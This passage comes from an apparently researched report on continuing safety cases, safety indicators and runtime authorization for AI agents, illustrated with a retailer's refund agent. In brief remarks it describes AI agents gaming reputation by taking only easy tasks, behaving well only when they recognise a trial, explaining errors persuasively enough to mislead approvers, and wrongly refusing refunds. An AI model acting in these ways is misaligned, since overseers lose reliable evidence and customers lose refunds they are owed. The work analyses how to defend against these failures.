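For a harm as severe as a database leak, 3,000 clean cases can add some support to a tested restriction but cannot replace one.

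Operating records are most informative about common mistakes, because there are failures to count. In a trial of 3,000 cases with the usual mix, the agent would handle about 600 large refunds. If it wrongly pays 24 of them, the measured error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 5.9%. Even at 5.9%, the expected loss would be 297 dollars a day if an employee still caught three in four wrongful large payments and the error rate on small refunds stayed at 1%. That is just within the retailer's tolerance of 300 dollars, so the trial would support keeping human approval for large refunds but leave almost no room to relax it.

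## How a safety argument is kept true as the agent changes

The retailer's trial gave it a reason to keep human approval for large refunds. To rely on that reason a year later, the retailer has to know which of its claims depend on the trial and which changes would make the trial irrelevant. A *continuing safety case* records both. For each claim, the deployer writes down the evidence, the assumptions under which it applies, a measurement that could show the claim is failing, and the person responsible for the claim. The deployer also lists *re-evaluation triggers*, which are changes or events that require new tests or a review of the limits.

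### Finding what a change has damaged

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case to get a finished system approved. According to Denney, Menzies and Pai in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), engineers in this tradition took any need to change the argument after the system entered service to mean that it had been invalid from the start. Kelly and McDermid, by contrast, argue in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a first safety case relies largely on predictions, so engineers will almost certainly have to revise it once they see how the system and its operators behave.

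Kelly and McDermid divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, context (including assumptions) and the argument that connects them. A change in the outside world challenges a requirement, a piece of evidence or part of the context. In the *damage phase*, the engineer marks that item with a cross and follows the recorded links to every claim that relies on it. In the *recovery phase*, the engineer chooses a repair. The repair may damage other claims, so the engineer repeats both phases until the argument is consistent again.

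The method works only if somebody notices the change. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers about a danger signal. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The train would be unchanged, but the safety case's assumption that drivers act on the warning would no longer hold. The employees who approve the agent's refunds could likewise start approving them without thinking.

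In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed looking for such changes in operating data and called the result a dynamic safety case. Habli's slides on that work, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe a cycle of four activities. The safety team identifies the main uncertainties in the argument, monitors data that bear on them, analyses whether the data have crossed a threshold, and responds by changing the system, the argument or both.

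Some responses can follow *update rules* written in advance. One of Habli's example rules removes a branch of the argument when traffic becomes denser than the branch allows for. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls too low. The retailer could write a rule that withdraws its clothing trial as evidence once electronics make up 5% of orders. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later connected such measurements to a model of the system's safeguards, so that counts from operation change the estimated risk.

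Few organisations seem to have put these ideas into practice. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% connected claims to monitoring in use and to decisions about the system.

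### Indicators that can prove a claim false

A *safety performance indicator* tests a particular claim by comparing a measurement taken in use with a threshold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to include these indicators in their safety cases. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold. The claim may still be false if it doesn't, because no indicator detects every way a claim can fail.

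*Lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened, such as wrongful payments. *Leading indicators* are meant to warn of harm before it occurs. One example is employees starting to approve refunds in five seconds, which probably means they aren't reading them. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it strongly recommends comparing leading indicators' predictions with later outcomes. Developers must also record which version of the system each measurement came from and consider whether a software update requires new indicators.

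Ratiu and colleagues then consider how the indicators themselves could fail. A warning may come too late, or the safety case may be too large for the indicators to cover. They propose *meta-indicators* to detect such failures. One is triggered when a loss occurs even though no indicator lower in the argument had crossed its threshold. If a customer receives a stranger's address while all the retailer's privacy indicators look normal, the retailer learns that it was measuring the wrong things. This warning still comes after the harm, so meta-indicators can improve the next set of indicators but can't guarantee that the present set is adequate.

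### A safety case for the refund desk

The retailer's top claim could be that, with its current model and tools, the agent can handle 500 clothing refunds a day with an average loss below 300 dollars and without revealing one customer's data to another. Four other claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Indicator and limit | Owner | Re-evaluation triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
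| *Spending cap:* the payment service rejects refunds above 200 dollars and holds large ones for approval | Tests in which engineers force forbidden payment attempts | The agent has no other way to pay | Payments above the cap or without the required approval: none | Payments engineer | A change to the payment service or the agent's tools |
| *Accuracy:* the agent wrongly pays about 1% of small refunds and 4% of large ones | The trial of 3,000 cases | The model, prompt and mix of cases stay the same | Errors in a weekly audit of 100 proposed large refunds: at most 8 | Head of customer service | A new model, prompt, product range or type of input |
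| *Approval:* employees catch at least three in four wrongful large payments | Planted cases with known answers | Real mistakes are no harder to spot than planted ones | Share of planted mistakes caught: at least 75% | Manager of the approval team | A new model, or more cases per employee |
| *Privacy:* the agent cannot reveal one customer's data to another | Tests of an account that opens one order at a time and cannot attach files | The harness clears the agent's memory between cases, and the agent reads only typed messages and the open order | Outgoing emails with details from another order: none | Data protection officer | A new tool, data source or type of input |

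The spending cap limits the damage from any single payment. Accuracy and approval together keep the expected loss at about 240 dollars a day.

The limit of 8 errors in the weekly audit allows for chance variation. If the limit were 4, an agent with a true error rate of 4% would exceed it in more than one week in three, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. A limit of 8 reduces false alarms to about one week in 50 but slows detection. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the audit would raise an alarm in only about two weeks in five, although the chance of at least one alarm within four weeks would be almost 90%.

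### A new model and a new tool

Suppose the supplier announces that it will replace the model in six weeks, and the retailer also wants to let the agent open email attachments because customers send photographs of damaged clothes and scanned receipts. The retailer can trace the effect of each change through the safety case.

| Claim | After the new model | After the agent can open attachments |
|---|---|---|
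| Spending cap | The tests survive, because the check runs outside the model | The tests survive if the attachment tool cannot reach the payment service |
| Accuracy | The retailer must repeat the tests, because the trial describes the old model | The retailer needs new tests with photographs, receipts and forgeries |
| Approval | The retailer must measure the catch rate again, with the new model's mistakes | The retailer must measure it on cases where employees have to check a file |
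| Privacy | The account tests survive after a check that the settings are the same | An assumption fails, so the retailer must test file access and hidden instructions |

A new model affects the accuracy claim and, less obviously, can also affect the claim about how well employees catch errors at approval. Employees read the agent's explanation before they decide, and a new model may explain its wrong decisions more persuasively. If employees caught only half of the wrongful large payments instead of three-quarters, the expected loss would rise from 240 to 360 dollars a day, even with the same error rates.

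Until the retailer has new results, it needs limits that do not depend on the safety claims now in doubt. After replaying last month's cases, it could let the new model pay 100 of the 400 small refunds a day and have staff handle everything else. The loss would reach 300 dollars a day only if the model wrongly paid 10% of those refunds, ten times the old rate. After 24 days, the model would have handled 2,400 small refunds. If it had wrongly paid 24 of them, the true error rate would probably be no higher than 1.5%, so the agent could handle all 400 small refunds at an expected loss of about 180 dollars a day or less.

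During the same 24 days, the model could propose decisions on large refunds without paying them. The retailer could calculate an error rate from the model's mistakes and use them as realistic planted cases for the employees. It could let the agent handle large refunds again once the new error rate and catch rate together kept the total under 300 dollars.

The retailer controls when the agent starts opening attachments, so the retailer should wait until it has the new model's results. If it made both changes in the same week and errors rose, it would not know which one to reverse. Once it has the results, it could start with a separate, isolated tool that reads each file without access to orders, email or payments, while a person decides every case with an attachment.

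Attachments also reveal a gap in the privacy indicator, which searches outgoing emails for details from other orders. If the harness kept all attachments in one shared folder, the agent might open the wrong customer's receipt and copy a bank detail from it. The indicator would miss this because the bank detail is not part of any order, so the retailer has to change the indicator before turning on the tool.

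Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may change a model without telling its customers, so a deployer won't always get six weeks' notice. The retailer can log the model version with every decision. It can also run a fixed set of old cases each day to look for changes that don't show up in the version number.

### Templates and whole-system arguments

Lee and colleagues offer a template for this kind of revision. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The supporting arguments are that the team followed a formal change procedure, that the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one, and that the indicators remain within limits declared beforehand. The final piece of evidence is an approval record.

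The test for a decline is too easy to pass with a small sample. If the old model makes 4 errors in 100 cases and the new one makes 8, the difference is not statistically significant, although the error rate may have doubled. The retailer should set the largest increase it will accept and require evidence that the true increase is smaller. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another template, which compares an AI system with an existing process.

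The example given for that template is a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people who scored bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the two people disagreed in 3.0% of cases on average, while a person and the model disagreed in 2.8%. The difference is less than half a case in 200, and agreement does not show that either score was right. The example shows how to fill in the template, but it includes no later update.

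A template helps with the structure of an argument but may not reveal a missing subject. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a broader framework, whose initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four connected arguments:

- The *ethics argument* covers trade-offs between safety and other values, such as fairness and privacy, and how the people affected come to accept them.
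- The *system safety argument* covers hazards and safeguards in the whole system, including human oversight.
- The *purpose-specific model argument* covers any model trained for one task, such as spotting pedestrians.
- The *general-purpose model argument* covers the abilities and safeguards of a model that developers built without a particular use in mind.

The retailer would depend on its supplier for much of the general-purpose model argument, but would have to write the system safety argument itself. Its safety case also omits wrongful refusals, which is a serious gap in the ethics argument. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy all four supporting claims, because they cover only wrongful payments and leaks. The retailer needs a fifth claim about wrongful refusals, supported by an audit of rejected requests. Without it, each tightening of the limits could shift losses from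 the retailer to its customers.

### Calculating confidence during use

A case with many indicators raises the question of how much one result should change confidence in a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate this automatically. *Subjective logic* divides an opinion about a claim into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

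b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and is usually 2. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply this method to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty because they did not fully know the quality of the test data.

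Once the software is in use, a monitor examines video frames in groups of ten. A frame counts as a failure if the software misses at least half the cones within a set distance. The monitor forms an opinion from each group and combines it with the existing opinion about the claim:

new opinion = ¬ω_I ⊠ (ω_C ⊕ ω_I)

Here ω_C is the opinion about the claim and ω_I is the opinion from the indicator. The operation ⊕ pools their evidence, so a group without failures raises belief a little. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ then moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the failures in the group.

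Suppose the retailer has audited 100 large refunds, of which 96 were right and 4 wrong, and then audits ten more. The figures below use the simplest form of the penalty, in which the share of belief that moves equals the indicator's disbelief.

| Result of the next ten audits | Belief from pooling the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| One error | 0.938 | 0.859 |

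Belief was 0.941 before the ten audits. After one error, it would return to that level after one more group of ten audits without errors under pooling alone, but only after 16 such groups with the penalty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want this asymmetry because a violation calls for a prompt response, while a group without errors is only weak evidence of safety.

They tested the method in a driving simulator, where it behaved as they intended. Belief fell as violations accumulated and rose during a stretch of driving without them. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained because there was little evidence. The tests did not examine whether a fall in belief predicts accidents, or whether operators who see the number make better decisions. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, whereas the retailer has to pay an auditor to find out whether a refund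 was right.

The choice of indicator can badly distort the result, as the refund example shows. If the retailer counts every wrong refund as a violation, and the agent keeps making errors at exactly the 4% rate found in testing, average belief still falls to about 0.53 after 30 groups and 0.25 after 100. This happens because the penalty for an error stays the same, while each clean group adds less as the record grows. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning, and suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists. The retailer should apply the penalty only to results that would be unlikely if its accuracy claim were true, such as more than 8 errors in a weekly audit.

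The decimals also suggest more precision than the method provides. The belief of 0.956 comes from the share of cones found, and would be the same whatever share was required for safety. The same test data would very strongly support the claim if the requirement were 90% and all but refute it if the requirement were 99%. A deployer can reduce this problem by making a narrower claim, such as "the error rate on large refunds is below 6%", and testing it with a statistical bound. The deployer could then use the subjective-logic score as an alarm, not as the probability that the agent is safe.

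### Confirmation, paperwork and overload

The people who write a safety case often want the system approved. A manager who has promised the new agent by Monday will probably look for evidence that it is ready, and may write the argument after deciding to release it. The usual remedy is to have someone independent challenge the argument. The retailer could give the review to someone who does not report to that manager and can delay the release.

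Reviewers can also attach *defeaters*, recorded reasons why a claim or its evidence may be wrong. One defeater for the approval claim is that employees catch planted mistakes only because they are obvious. The retailer could answer it by testing employees with real mistakes from earlier audits. An unanswered defeater should lead to a tighter limit or a narrower claim, because recording an objection accomplishes little if nobody has to respond.

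A second danger is that the document replaces the work it describes. The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry, as Habli quotes it, warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". Habli, Hawkins and colleagues agree that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise when organisations adopt the document without the habit of questioning their own safety. A continuing safety case could make this worse, because it creates more forms to update. A practical check is whether a failed indicator has ever changed what the agent may do. If the retailer has missed thresholds for six months without changing any of the agent's limits, its safety case is probably only paperwork.

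These remedies are plausible, but they do not make up for the lack of evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have relied instead on theory and common-sense arguments.

*Accountable partial understanding* describes agents that produce code, tests and incident summaries faster than people can review them. If an employee needs ten minutes to assess each case, a day's 500 cases would take more than 83 hours. People may also accept a fluent summary without checking the evidence behind it.

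Software can help by rerunning tests, marking evidence that a new model version has made out of date, and alerting the owner of each affected claim. It could also tighten permissions automatically, but a person should decide whether new evidence is good enough to restore a claim. *Accountable partial understanding* proposes two measures for checking such arrangements, *evidence linkage* and *invalidation latency*. The retailer could check the first by asking for the evidence behind ten randomly chosen claims, and the second by timing how soon after a model change somebody marks the old trial as out of date.

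### The dispute over frontier-AI safety cases

The retailer also depends on its supplier's argument about the model, and researchers disagree about how to write such an argument for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues criticise the emphasis on release and also question the reason for using safety cases at all. AI researchers point to their use in older industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the researchers do not adopt those industries' methods.

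Feakins and colleagues give several examples of such departures. Clymer and colleagues, in an early paper on AI safety cases, concentrate on deployment decisions and suggest turning some safety arguments into hard standards, whereas British safety-case regulation sets goals and lets companies argue how they will meet them. Hilton and colleagues propose a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which Feakins and colleagues think would split up decisions that affect one another. Hilton and colleagues also seem to reserve arguments about an organisation's safety culture for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues argue that a more capable and opaque system needs a safe organisation around it even more.

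The criticised authors answer some of the criticism in their own work. As Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment and wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues treat updating safety cases after deployment as an open research problem, so they do not assume that safety work ends at release. They also note that harm from frontier models is unusually hard to predict because the models' workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended.

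Lee and colleagues give another reason to depart from older practice. Engineers design an aircraft engine to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier models.

The central criticism still has merit. A developer chooses its training data, methods and safeguards before the final tests, and can explain how those choices reduce a hazard even if it cannot predict every ability the system will have. Despite the departures, AI researchers have adopted two useful things from older industries, the structured argument and the rule that whoever wants to use a system must show that it is safe. Copying the older methods more closely would not prove that they work for AI.

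Greenblatt, another critic whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to writing a document to justify a decision that has already been made.

A deployer can follow established practice in its own system even if its supplier does not. The retailer cannot change how the supplier trained the model, but before the agent handled a real case, it removed the export function and put the refund cap in the payment service. The retailer can use the supplier's safety case as evidence that covers one model version and has an expiry date, and keep its own argument about the refund desk when the next version arrives.

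## Prototypes that adjust an agent's authority during use

When an indicator in the retailer's safety case fails, someone still has to change the agent's permissions. If the alert arrives on Friday evening and the responsible manager reads it on Monday morning, the agent will have handled more than a thousand cases under limits that the evidence no longer supports. Researchers have therefore proposed software that adjusts an agent's authority while the agent is in use.

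Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent taking on tasks from people or other agents should keep an access right only while it meets the required measures of trust. Software should cancel the right at once if the agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The paper presents this as a framework for future protocols, while three other proposals specify their rules in enough detail for someone to program and examine them.

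### Deriving authority from evidence

Shajari builds his distinction between valid and applicable evidence into a system called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). It works out an agent's current authority in four steps:

1. The deployer declares a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
2. The system looks at the available evidence E and the present conditions X, such as the model version, the tools and the state of the market. It keeps only the evidence that is both valid now and applicable to those conditions: E* = {e in E : Valid(e) and Applicable(e, X)}.
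3. It determines which claims C the surviving evidence supports.
4. A policy P turns those claims into current authority: A = F(ceiling, X, E*, C, P), with A ≤ ceiling.

The last sign means that A is no more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. Authority here has many parts, including permitted actions, value limits, required approvals and how independently the agent may work, so the system can reduce one part without changing the others.

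If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the old trial no longer supports the accuracy claim. The retailer's policy might then lower the cap to 50 dollars. The agent could still look up orders, because that permission depends on other evidence. Once a new trial supports the claim, the policy could restore the cap to 200 dollars, but the cap could not go higher unless a person raised the ceiling.

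ACCA identifies the evidence affected by a change by following recorded links from conditions to evidence, claims and permissions, much as Kelly and McDermid's engineers trace the effects of a change through a written safety case. Some policies also respond directly to a condition. For example, the retailer could stop all payments during a security alert without first reassessing any test results.

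### Rejecting approvals that are out of date

An agent's authority can change after the system approves an action but before the agent takes it. ACCA handles this by numbering each version of the agent's authority. The number goes up whenever that authority expands or shrinks, and every approval includes the number that was current when the system issued it.

In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and then waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. A program that relied on the earlier approval would act on an authorization that no longer holds. ACCA instead compares the two version numbers just before the order goes out and rejects the order because they differ. The agent can ask again, but the order must then pass the full check under version 42. The limit fell because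 the evidence changed, while the policy stayed the same.

One number covers all of an agent's authority, so changing any part of that authority cancels every pending approval. If the retailer stopped its agent from sending email, the agent would also have to request its pending 20-dollar refunds again.

The version number may also stay unchanged when there is a problem with a single action. In Shajari's example, an agent is allowed to place orders of up to 10,000 dollars and has clearance from the compliance department for one order of 8,000. If the department withdraws that clearance, the agent's general limit stays the same, and so does the version number. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases, but his prototype doesn't include it.

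### What the trading prototype did

Shajari added ACCA to an open-source trading program and connected it to a simulated broker. He then made controlled changes and recorded what happened to the agent's authority.

| Change or request | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a type of investment or action that nobody has authorised | The system rejects the request before it reaches the broker |
| A less-tested model replaces the original | The agent's authority shrinks |
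| The market moves outside the conditions covered by the tests, then returns | The order limit falls from 10,000 to 1,000 dollars and the agent may only propose practice orders; its authority returns when the market does |
| Two policies respond to the same loss of evidence | One allows only proposals of up to 1,000 dollars; the other allows live orders of up to 5,000 |
| Somebody changes the colour theme of the dashboard | Authority stays the same, and earlier approvals remain good |
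| The agent presents an approval from version 1 after version 2 has begun | The system rejects it, and the broker receives no order |

The last test covers only part of the scenario with versions 41 and 42, because it presented the old approval directly to the checking software, without a queue.

Much still depends on the deployer's choice of policy. Given the same evidence, one of the two policies limited the agent to proposals of up to 1,000 dollars, while the other allowed live orders of up to 5,000 dollars. ACCA can apply either policy consistently, but the tests don't show which limit was right.

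This single-author preprint covers one simulated domain, and Shajari designed the framework, the software and the tests himself. He has also applied for patents on parts of the approach. All 93 tests passed, but 20 of them concern an unfinished security version that he doesn't count as evidence. The other 73 show that the program does what he intended in the cases he chose. They don't measure how often it would make a bad decision in use, or compare it with another way of updating permissions. They also don't test an agent that starts with little authority and earns more, since the prototype only took authority away and gave it back.

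In Shajari's test of the unfinished security version, recalculating an agent's authority took about 3.6 millionths of a second, not counting the time needed to gather evidence or contact other services. This speed would seldom matter to the retailer, because the slow step would be a weekly audit or a 24-day trial.

### Restricting quickly and restoring slowly

A system that reacts to every bad reading could switch an agent's permissions on and off all day, while one that waits for certainty leaves a failing agent in charge for too long. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, examine a rule that treats the two directions differently. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) starts from three estimates between 0 and 1, for trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), and combines them into a score:

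g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At each interval, TRAP does one of three things:

- *Restrict.* If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches the new score.
- *Raise.* If the score is at least 0.05 above the boundary of the next level for three intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level.
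- *Hold.* Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Suppose the refund agent has a trust estimate of 0.70, a stability of 0.75 and a risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.535, which puts it at level 3. A burst of complaints then cuts trust to 0.40 and stability to 0.60, and raises risk to 0.70. The score falls to 0.24, and the agent drops straight to level 1. It needs three readings in a row of at least 0.40 to return to level 2.

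Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on 100 computer-generated histories of 100 intervals each. In every history, conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The researchers ran TRAP and four other rules on the same histories, so differences in the results could not come from the data. The table shows average results for TRAP and three of the others. The symmetric rule needs three readings in a row to change the level in either direction, the risk rule uses only R, and the fixed rule never changes the level. The last two columns show how many of the 20 intervals of decline the agent spent at a higher level than its score justified.

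| Rule | Changes of level per history | Intervals before first restriction | Intervals before first increase in recovery | Excess authority, sudden decline | Excess authority, decline over ten intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 3.0 | 0 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| Symmetric | 3.5 | 2 | 17.1 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Risk only | 6.1 | 0 | 2.3 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Fixed | 0 | Never | Never | 19.9 | 17.9 |

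When the decline was sudden, TRAP restricted the agent sooner than the symmetric rule and changed the level slightly less often, avoiding the expected trade-off. The risk rule reacted just as fast but changed the level twice as often, and 24% of its increases in authority came during the decline, when the agent should have been losing authority.

TRAP made its first step back up earlier than the symmetric rule in 34 of the 99 histories where a comparison was possible, and the two rules tied in the other 65. This overstates TRAP's advantage in recovery, because the measure doesn't cover the return to the original level. TRAP also often falls further, so its first step up probably requires a lower score. More of its increases came while trust was still below 0.60 (56%, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule).

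A stricter rule for restoring authority added little stability. Raising the margin for an increase from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed the first increase by 3.4 intervals, but the authority level changed only about 0.3 fewer times per history.

TRAP has a serious weakness in handling gradual decline, as the last column of the table shows. If the refund agent's score fell steadily from 0.535 to 0.24 over ten intervals, each drop would be only about 0.03, below the 0.10 threshold, so the agent would keep its level 3 authority throughout. In the simulations of a ten-interval decline, TRAP never restricted an agent and did no better than the fixed rule. Gradual decline is a realistic danger for the retailer, for example if forged receipts get better over months. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested it.

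The agent's level also depends on its past. In one example, two agents have the same score of 0.536, but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3 because they reached that score by different routes. An auditor who saw only the level could not tell how well either agent was currently doing.

No AI agent took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the three estimates at random within set ranges, and the levels had no permissions attached. The results show how the rule responds to certain patterns of numbers, which helps in rejecting a bad rule before anyone relies on it.

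### Promotion one skill at a time

TRAP gives an agent one level of authority for everything it does. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a separate level for each skill. An agent first watches a professional work. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. At the next level, it prepares actions that take effect only after a person approves them. At the highest level, it acts alone under monitoring.

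To decide on a promotion, the deployer divides the agent's work on a skill into successive windows of equal size. The correction rate ρ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Apart from the step from watching to drafting, which needs only a person's approval after a period of observation, an agent moves up if

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), and ρ(now) ≤ τ, and Q, and H

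Here τ is the highest acceptable correction rate. Q means that a required share of outputs passes a quality score, and it applies only if the deployer has a validated way to score them. H means that a person has explicitly approved the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate passes another threshold or the agent receives too much unfamiliar input. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new approval.

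For instance, employees might correct 12, 9, 7 and 4 of the agent's decisions in four successive windows of 100 large refunds. If τ is 5%, the agent meets the first two conditions, and the manager can then decide whether to let it act alone.

The condition about improvement causes two problems. An agent that never needed a correction would never qualify, because its correction rate couldn't fall below zero. An agent that didn't improve could also meet the condition by chance. If its true correction rate stayed at 4%, the latest rate would be lower than the earlier one about 43% of the time in windows of 100. The retailer would do better to drop this condition and require strong evidence that the rate is below τ.

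A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend regular checks with planted errors, but their formula sets no condition on the results. The retailer could add one and also adjust the correction rate for missed errors. If employees catch only three in four mistakes and correct 4 refunds in 100, the agent probably made more than 5 errors, which would put it above the 5% limit.

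Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, report a small pilot that doesn't test any of this, since no agent gained or lost authority. One model wrote answers to between 40 and 60 requests in each condition, and another model graded them. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot suggests that monitoring can detect a drop in quality and help correct it, though the paper gives no margins of error.

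### What counts as evidence

| System | Evidence | What lowers authority | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | Tests, monitoring and reviews that still apply to present conditions | A required claim loses its support, or the policy changes | New or restored support for a claim, up to the ceiling |
| TRAP | Estimates of trust, stability and risk | A fall of more than 0.10 in the score | Three high scores in a row |
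| Digital Apprentice | Corrections by people and, where available, quality scores | Too many corrections or too much unfamiliar input | A low, falling correction rate and a person's approval |

ACCA takes the most work to set up, because someone has to write down the conditions under which each piece of evidence applies, but the retailer can then trace a lower cap to the claim that failed. TRAP needs far less preparation once the three estimates exist, but Shihab and colleagues don't explain how a refund desk would obtain them. Its score also allows good results to offset bad ones. An agent with perfect trust and stability would score 0.6 at the maximum risk, which is enough to qualify for level 3.

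The Digital Apprentice gets its evidence from ordinary work, so collecting it takes little extra effort, but less of it comes in after an agent is promoted. When the agent acts alone, people review only exceptions, and a mistake that nobody notices counts as a success. The correction rate could then fall even while the agent was getting worse. The retailer would therefore have to keep auditing a random sample of refunds from agents that no longer need approval.

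### Rewards for easy work

An agent's record of success can reflect easy cases as much as skill. In the retailer's usual mix, the agent makes about 1.6 errors in 100 cases. If staff handled all the large refunds for a month, the rate would fall to 1 in 100 without any change in the agent. A manager who saw the lower rate might let the agent handle large refunds, even though it had handled none that month.

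Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could deliberately inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the general score with a set of credentials, each for a particular kind of work. Separate levels for each skill serve the same purpose if the skills are narrow enough. If the retailer treated all refunds as one skill, an agent could still raise its level by accepting only simple, low-risk refunds.

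Narrow skills take longer to assess. If 1% of the retailer's customers write in Spanish, the agent handles five such cases a day, and a window of 100 cases takes 20 days to fill. Weber and Taneja's formula requires at least four windows for promotion, or 80 days. The retailer could speed this up with test cases, but Shajari points out that success in practice trading is weak evidence that an agent can handle live problems, such as prices that move while an order is going through. He also wants evidence for promotion to come from sources that the agent doesn't control, such as protected logs and hidden tests.

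None of these precautions would stop an agent from behaving well only when it recognises that it is in a trial. Shajari acknowledges that evidence from such a trial could pass both his validity and applicability checks and still mislead the deployer.

### Changes that nobody observes

All three systems can respond only to information that reaches them. If the supplier changes the model without telling the retailer, ACCA continues to treat the old trial as applicable. The authority version stays the same, so the version check accepts every approval. Shajari fed each change directly to the software, so his tests did not measure how many changes a monitor would miss or how long it would take to notice the others. The system also depends on a complete set of links. A change in customers' habits will have no effect if nobody recorded that the trial assumed the old ones.

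The retailer can reduce this risk by making permissions expire unless someone renews the evidence. With weekly renewal, a missing audit would restrict the agent even if nobody noticed a problem. Expiry doesn't help if the audit happens but misses the change, as the retailer's weekly audit often would.

More sensitive monitoring brings the opposite risk. Shajari describes an attacker who repeatedly creates signs of trouble so that the system keeps restricting the agent. A competitor could send the refund desk hundreds of suspicious messages and force the staff to handle every case by hand. He recommends responding immediately to well-established failures, such as proven software tampering, and looking for more evidence when the signs are ambiguous. A waiting period before restoring authority can prevent repeated switching, but he warns that it must not delay an urgent restriction.

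### From simulation to a live refund desk

In a live system, unlike with the simulated broker, the version check would work only until the retailer loses control of the action. If the payment service checks the number and then sends a refund to an outside bank, the agent's authority may change before the bank accepts the refund. Once the bank has accepted it, a new version number can't reverse it. The retailer could close this gap for store credit by checking the version and recording the credit in a single database operation, but for card refunds it would need the bank's cooperation.

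The published tests also don't show whether adjusting authority automatically would prevent more harm than simpler methods. A retailer could write a short list of changes that always suspend the agent, and make each approval expire after five minutes. A queued refund approved before a change could then go through at most five minutes after it. Shajari says a fair test, which nobody has yet run, would compare ACCA with well-built alternatives of this kind, giving every system the same information at the same time. For each system, it would count the outdated actions that got through, the legitimate work interrupted, the hours people spent on maintenance, and the changes missed, including kinds the designers had not planned for.

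Until someone does, the retailer could run such a system for a few months with the power to restrict the agent but not to promote it. A wrong restriction would send some refunds to staff, which takes time, whereas a wrong promotion could cost money or expose customers' data. An auditor could check each restriction, and a sample of the days without one, to see whether the agent's decisions had become worse.

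## What observation of deployed agents shows

Software that adjusts an agent's authority has so far been tested only with simulated brokers, random numbers and small pilots. In real use, employees' habits change, customers adapt and agents' memories fill up. Deployment simulation can't show these changes either, because the people in the replayed conversations can't react to the new model. Researchers have begun to observe the changes through usage records, surveys, ratings of working agents and open-ended attacks. Their findings help a deployer decide what to keep measuring, but none of the studies tests whether better evaluation or tighter limits reduce incidents.

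### How people supervise a coding agent

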